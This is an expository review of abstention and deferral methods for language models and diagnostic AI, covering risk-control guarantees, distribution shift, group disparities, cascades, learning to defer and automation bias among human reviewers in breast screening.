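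Trying many thresholds raises the number of accepted cases needed, because one threshold may pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's proof divides the permitted chance of failure equally among the thresholds. With 100 thresholds, the upper limit on the error rate after n accepted cases with no errors rises from 3/n to about 7.6/n, so certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% takes about 7,600 such cases. Their experiments instead use a method that tests thresholds in a fixed order. That method has to stop at the first threshold that fails, but their published algorithm continues and keeps the last one that passes, so the proof doesn't cover the procedure they ran.

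The measured results still mostly met the targets. The team tested seven open models, using semantic entropy over ten samples as the score, and randomly split the questions into calibration and test sets 100 times. The table shows results for five of the models on trivia questions, with a target of 5% and the exact limit. The last two columns are averages over the splits that produced a threshold.

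| Model | Error rate without abstention | Splits with no valid threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0 | 62% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 0 | 72% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 4 | 39% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 34 | 24% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 99 | 30% | 5.7% |

Without abstention, Llama made more errors than Qwen2.5-14B, but with abstention it could answer more questions within the limit, so semantic entropy must have separated Llama's right and wrong answers better. For Vicuna-7B, the only split that produced a threshold exceeded the target. This is compatible with the guarantee, under which a split with no threshold counts as a success. But a designer who kept trying new calibration sets until one produced a threshold would lose the guarantee.

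### When the cases or the prompt change

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration set and that the model and prompt stay the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the mix of cases changes. The study set thresholds for three small models on school science questions, with a 10% limit on selective risk. One calibration set contained equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of its test set was hard. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded 10% in 500 trials.

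| Model | Same mix, one threshold | More hard questions, one threshold | More hard questions, a threshold for each difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 15% | 11% |

Some of the failures with an unchanged mix are probably noise, since a system with a true error rate just under 10% will sometimes exceed it on a few hundred test questions. The increase after the change is too large to be noise. Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by each model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

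A new prompt can weaken risk control more than a new mix of cases. When the team switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but kept the old threshold, selective risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell to 36%, from 87% with the original prompt. Switching to more formal wording had almost no effect. Designers can't easily predict which changes matter, so each new prompt or model version needs a new calibration.

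Mistakes in the calibration answer key usually make the system more cautious. When Salem and colleagues reversed 10% of the right-or-wrong labels at random, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 9%, because many right answers now counted as errors. Mistakes that aren't random could be more dangerous, because if the people who wrote the answer key shared the model's misconception, the model's errors would count as right and the threshold would be too loose.

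### Averages that hide groups

Abstention can make a system worse for one group while improving it overall. Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have a common form of a disease and 100 have a rare form, and the model is often confidently wrong about the rare form.

| | Common form | Rare form | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, every case answered | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
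| Wrong, after abstention | 15 of 700 (2.1%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 43 of 780 (5.5%) |

The overall error rate falls by more than half, but the remaining answers are more likely to be wrong for a patient with the rare form. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found this pattern in practice and warns that abstention can appear to work well if nobody checks each group separately. Abstention can still work well for models that are equally accurate on every group before they abstain.

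Groups can also differ in coverage. Cooper and colleagues' ensemble abstained more often for men on census data. If an application takes an extra week to review when the ensemble abstains, the group with more abstentions waits longer on average, even when the error rates are equal.

Salem and colleagues address unequal error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group and using a stricter confidence level to account for the number of groups. On the science questions, grouped by difficulty level, this cut violations of the 10% limit from 11% of trials to none for Qwen3-4B and from 9% to none for Llama. No violations in 500 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 3/500, or 0.6%. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama.

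Protecting every group also takes more data. To certify a 1% error rate in each of ten groups at once, a designer would need about 530 accepted cases with no errors from each group, or 5,300 in total. When a group is too small for its own threshold, Salem and colleagues' method applies the threshold of a larger group that contains it. The method then limits only the larger group's average error rate, and the smaller group's rate may be higher.

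### Agreement against cross-examination

A calibration set can show how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, but it can't improve a poor signal. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) compared agreement among samples with a form of cross-examination on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question and supported its answer with three to five separate claims. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could accept the argument, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, and Sonnet could then defend its answer or change it. The system treated an answer as reliable only if Haiku accepted it and Sonnet had never changed it. In a stricter version, Haiku had to challenge the argument at least once before accepting it.

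| Signal for giving an answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight samples agree | 72% | 8.5% | 8 |
| Cross-examination | 77% | 15.8% | about 3 |
| Cross-examination with a compulsory challenge | 65% | 10.1% | about 6 |
| Sonnet plays both roles in one response | 63% | 16.1% | 1 |

Agreement was the better signal here, although it took more compute than the basic cross-examination. To match that method's 77% coverage, the vote would have needed to answer ten more questions. Even if it got all ten wrong, its error rate would have been 14.5%, still below the basic cross-examination's 15.8%. The stricter cross-examination had lower coverage and a higher error rate than the vote, but the difference in error rates was small for a test of this size.

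Cross-examination was more useful as an addition to the vote. The stricter version rejected eight of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed, along with 27 right ones. A higher vote threshold could not have rejected those wrong answers, because the samples were already unanimous. Answering only when both the vote and cross-examination were favourable reduced selective risk to 3.7% and coverage to 54%.

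The method depends on a questioner that can evaluate answers on the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, only 15% of the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted were right, compared with 22% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku accepted claims it couldn't evaluate. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better, but 41% of the accepted answers were still wrong. Someone has to know the right answers to find out that the accepted ones are less accurate, although the paper describes this reversal as a warning sign that needs no known answers.

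### Asking the model to check itself

Asking a model once whether its own answer is right takes less compute. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tried this with five small models, using the probability the model gave to the reply "True" as the confidence score. The simplest alternative was to use the total probability the model had originally given to the words of its answer, which needs no second call.

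On school science questions, self-checking lowered Qwen2.5-7B's selective risk from 14.8% with the original probability to 12.1% when the model answered only the highest-scoring half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, self-checking raised it from 25.7% to 35.1%. TinyLlama, the smallest model, usually gave its wrong answers on TruthfulQA higher scores than its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to rate it as correct when asked again. Phalod did not test vote share, so these results can't show whether self-checking is better than agreement between sampled answers.

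Comparing selective risk can easily mix up a method's ability to choose right answers with its ability to recognize them. At 80% coverage on the science questions, self-checking had a higher selective risk than the original probability (27.1% against 23.5%), even though it was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.75). The two methods were scoring different answers. Self-checking scored the option with the highest average probability per token, while the other method scored the option with the highest total probability, which was probably right more often.

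### Training a model to abstain

Zhang and colleagues separate these two abilities when they ask whether developers should train models to abstain. For a method with coverage c, they break selective risk down as

risk = r₀/c − G − D × (1 − c)/c.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G is the number of errors training corrected, minus the number it introduced, as a share of the answered questions. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. A high G means the model answers better, and a high D means it abstains on the right questions.

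They applied this to TruthRL, a training method that rewards a model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Across three open models and three sets of factual questions, D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% when the researchers instead used the original model and withheld the answers with the highest semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, with an average G of 5.1%.

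This suggested training a model only for accuracy and using a separate threshold to decide when to abstain. The table compares the approaches at each trained method's coverage, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. The last column replaces semantic entropy with a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

| Method of training to abstain | Selective risk of that method | Original model, entropy threshold | Accuracy training, entropy threshold | Accuracy training, classifier threshold |
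|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the spread of samples matched or beat trained abstention in most of these comparisons, and the designer could adjust it afterwards. Models trained to abstain were harder to adjust. By Chow's reasoning, a model trained with TruthRL's standard rewards should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 should raise that cutoff to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 should reduce the cutoff to 25%. Yet when Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with these rewards, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations.

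Training can still save computation if the model decides before it answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between attempting a question and passing it to a stronger system. They scored the choices with macro F1, which combines performance on questions the model should attempt and questions it should pass on, with 1 as a perfect score. On mathematics, a trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.80, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five full answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy. The trained model used about 150 tokens per decision.

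However, Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics question as solvable by the model if any of five attempts was right, so a model can be judged correct to attempt a question that it gets wrong four times out of five. A high-stakes system would need a stricter definition before it used the model's decision to answer as a reason to skip human review.

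## What happens to the cases that are handed on?

Handing a case on reduces harm only if whoever decides it next is less likely than the system to get it wrong. Selective risk doesn't count these cases, which are usually the hardest. In breast screening, dividing the work between people and AI has saved reading time and may have found more cancers. But in experiments, people often gave up a correct judgement when a machine contradicted it.

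### Counting the errors on both sides

Let c be the system's coverage, e₁ its error rate on the cases it answers, and e₂ the error rate of whoever decides the rest. Then

total error = c × e₁ + (1 − c) × e₂.

Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong if it answered them all, and a reviewer would get 80 of the same 1,000 wrong. The model answers the 800 cases it is most confident about, with 24 errors, and passes the other 200 to the reviewer.

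| Who decides the 200 hard cases | Errors on the other 800 | Errors on the 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| A reviewer who is wrong on 8% of them | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| A reviewer who is wrong on 30% of them | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| The same reviewer, overloaded | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The second row assumes that the deferred cases are no harder for the reviewer than the others. If 60 of the reviewer's 80 mistakes would fall among these 200 cases, deferral removes only 16 errors. The total is then 84, slightly more than if the reviewer had decided every case, although the reviewer does only a fifth of the work. In the last row, the reviewer has time to examine only 120 cases properly and rushes the other 80, getting half of them wrong. This cancels the whole gain from deferral, even though the system's selective risk is still 3%.

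Deferral also causes delay, which can rise sharply near the limit of a reviewer's capacity. Suppose 40 cases arrive per hour and one reviewer can finish 10 per hour. If arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from referral to decision is 1/(10 − λ) hours under a standard queueing formula, where λ is the number of referrals per hour. Deferring 20% of cases gives an average of 30 minutes, deferring 22.5% gives an hour, and at 25% the queue grows without limit.

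### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to abstention. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced that penalty with the reviewer's expected loss on each case, and called the approach learning to defer. They proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the reviewer's loss is constant.

For example, a model may be poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. A rule based on the model's confidence would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. The same reasoning applies if the doctor is biased against a group of patients and the model is less biased.

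Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when every error is equally bad and review is free. The system should defer when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as that of the model's best answer. If review has a cost, the system should defer when

model's chance of error > reviewer's chance of error + (cost of review / cost of an error).

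The 0.1% cutoff in the previous section's pharmacy example holds only if the pharmacist is always right. If the pharmacist is wrong on 2% of the cases handed on, the cutoff rises to 2.1%.

To learn such a rule, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training rewards the model for giving weight to the correct answer, and to "defer" whenever the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, an answer with probability η of being correct gets a weight of η/(1 + m), and "defer" gets m/(1 + m), where m is the expert's chance of being right. If the best answer has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert has an 80% chance of being right, the weights are 0.39 and 0.44, so the system defers.

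Training the model and the deferral rule together can also change what the model learns. In one example, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. A model trained alone compromises between the groups and classifies neither well, but one trained with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller one.

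The method needs records of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers. Later versions, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews, choose among several experts, so they need these records for each expert.

### Escalating to a stronger model

The next decision-maker can also be another model. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a cascade of models that judges which of two texts people would prefer. Mistral-7B, a small model, judges first. Low-confidence cases go to GPT-3.5 and, if its confidence is also low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is low too, the system abstains.

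Jung and colleagues compute the confidence score with a method they call simulated annotators. They ask the same model up to five times, each time showing it a few example judgements from a different person. They average the probabilities the model gives each option and use the highest average as the confidence. This resembles a vote over five versions of a prompt, except that it uses the probabilities instead of counting how often each option comes out on top.

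This cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its rate of agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095 on one dataset and from 0.196 to 0.039 on another. Most of the improvement did not depend on imitating real people, because the gaps still fell to 0.113 and 0.079 when the researchers gave the example judgements random labels.

A calibration set, usually 500 comparisons with human labels, determines when each model may answer, using an upper confidence limit like the one in the previous section. For at least 90% of calibration sets, the system is guaranteed to agree with people at the target rate on the cases it judges. The table shows results for real conversations with chatbots.

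| System | Target agreement | Coverage | Actual agreement | Cost (one GPT-4 call per case = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | none | 100% | 77.8% | 1.00 |
| Cascade, one prompt per model | 80% | 77.6% | 80.2% | 0.22 |
| Cascade without GPT-4 | 80% | 68.3% | 80.3% | 0.13 |
| Cascade, one prompt per model | 85% | 60.9% | 85.2% | 0.66 |
| Cascade, five prompts per model | 85% | 63.2% | 85.8% | 2.85 |

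The cascades met their targets in 90% to 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Using five prompts instead of one cost more than four times as much and added only 2.3 points of coverage. The paper's reported saving of about 40% for five prompts is relative to asking GPT-4 five times per case.

These costs exclude the 22% to 39% of cases that the cascades with GPT-4 left undecided. People also found such cases harder. With a target of 90%, an average of 81.5% of human annotators agreed with the majority on the cases the system declined to judge, compared with 90.2% on those it judged. A single human reviewer would therefore disagree with the majority almost twice as often on the declined cases.

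The guarantee covers only agreement with people, so if most people prefer a fluent but wrong answer, a judge that shares their preference counts as correct. A medical or legal cascade would need a calibration set with verified answers. Escalation also can't correct the first model's confident errors, because those cases never reach the stronger model, which might make the same errors anyway.

### Dividing scans between AI and radiologists

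*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a deferral system for diagnostic AI that hospitals cannot retrain. CoDoC learns from past cases that record the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates whether the AI or clinicians do better at each score, weighing missed disease against false alarms, and defers to clinicians where they do better.

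Researchers tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women screened for breast cancer in England, where two people normally read each mammogram. When CoDoC could defer to this double reading, it matched the cancer detection rate of double reading alone. It cut the number of women recalled for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

Deferral did not always help. In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial AI systems but did not improve the two most accurate. Even a more flexible rule trained on the test cases themselves barely helped those two. Both systems were already so much better than the radiologists that their scores could not identify a group of cases worth handing over.

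Other systems have divided the work very differently. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that its system reduced the number of liver assessments that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%. The radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, and the model at recognizing early fibrosis. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* describes a system that looked for other illnesses in medical records and had to pass on about half the patients to raise its F1 score from 0.70 to 0.82.

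CoDoC's results come from decisions clinicians had already made in ordinary work, so they can't show how a radiologist would perform on a list of only doubtful cases.

### Breast screening with AI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on AI in routine use at 12 German sites. The AI marked 57% of examinations as normal. It also alerted radiologists when they judged an examination normal that it had rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the AI did not replace either of them.

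After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a relative increase of 17.6%, and the recall rate was no higher. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the study was not randomized. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations marked normal and 30 seconds on those with no mark.

Such a label is meant to speed up reading, but it could also make radiologists less careful. Among examinations that the AI classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women when at least one of them used the AI, and 25 in 107,164 when neither did, or 1.3 per 10,000 compared with 2.3. The numbers are small and the two groups may have differed, so this is only weak evidence that radiologists trusted the label too much. The alerts helped to find 204 cancers, far more than this difference suggests the radiologists missed.

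*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens in Britain when AI replaces one of the two readers, using past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. Pairs of readers from a group of 22 made new decisions on the cases that needed arbitration, the review that settles disagreements. One centre also sends cases to arbitration when both readers want a recall.

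| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial human readings | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations, first centre | 891 | 2,158 |
| Arbitrations, second centre | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Cancers detected, including those found up to 39 months later | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer correctly not recalled | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The AI halved the initial readings but increased arbitrations by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimated that it saved 40% of reading time, assuming an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, but their published counts give a saving of about 34%. An arbitration would have to take as long as 25 readings to cancel the saving, but the people whose time the AI saves may not be the ones who do the arbitrations.

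Arbitration also removed much of the AI's potential benefit. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 34% of the cancers that doctors found at the next screening round. After it, only 8% of those women were still marked for recall. Across all types of cancer, the arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases with a known location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so not all of these decisions were clear mistakes. The arbitrators also removed most of the false alarms, so a rule that always trusted the AI would have recalled many more healthy women.

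### When reviewers trust a unanimous verdict

A system that defers when its samples disagree rarely shows a reviewer a unanimous verdict. But if review is compulsory, people also check the cases on which every sample agrees. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one, and that correlated errors make unanimously wrong panels more common.

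In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured how people respond to such panels. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave a first answer, saw the advice, then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each 70% accurate, with explanations written by GPT-4o. The table covers panels of three, in cases where a participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

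| Task | Kept a right answer, panel unanimous | Kept a right answer, panel split | Switched to the right answer, panel unanimous | Switched to the right answer, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Unanimity made people more likely to accept both good and bad advice. Some of this extra trust was reasonable, because unanimous panels of independently varying models are right more often than split ones. But it does harm when the panel is unanimously wrong, which is when review matters most. Suppose the models are unanimously wrong on 100 cases, and reviewers working alone would answer 80 of them correctly. If reviewers kept only 42% of those correct answers after seeing the models' verdict, they would catch about 34 of the errors.

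*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people trust agreement between an AI's verdicts even when it doesn't predict accuracy. GPT-5.1 judged whether used cars were overpriced, giving one verdict from photographs, one from specifications and an overall verdict from both. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the first two agreed. All 240 participants saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the other two.

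Seeing the partial verdicts made participants more likely to follow correct advice (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but less likely to overrule wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The partial verdicts changed decisions only when they agreed, so telling a reviewer that the samples were split may not be enough to make them look more closely.

Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have built more trust than a real system would earn.

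*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan, tested doctors trained in the use of AI. According to a talk notice from KAUST, a Saudi university (*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, 2026), wrong advice from a language model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points relative to that of unassisted doctors. According to the trial's abstract, however, the comparison was with doctors who received error-free advice. If the abstract is correct, some of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

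One possible safeguard is to show the machine's verdict only after the reviewer has made a judgement. The German alerts worked this way, and radiologists rejected just over half of the 2,233 they saw. But Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers. A designer therefore has to measure e₂ by having reviewers decide deferred cases with known answers, at their normal workload and with the machine's verdict shown as it would be in use, rather than by testing reviewers working alone.
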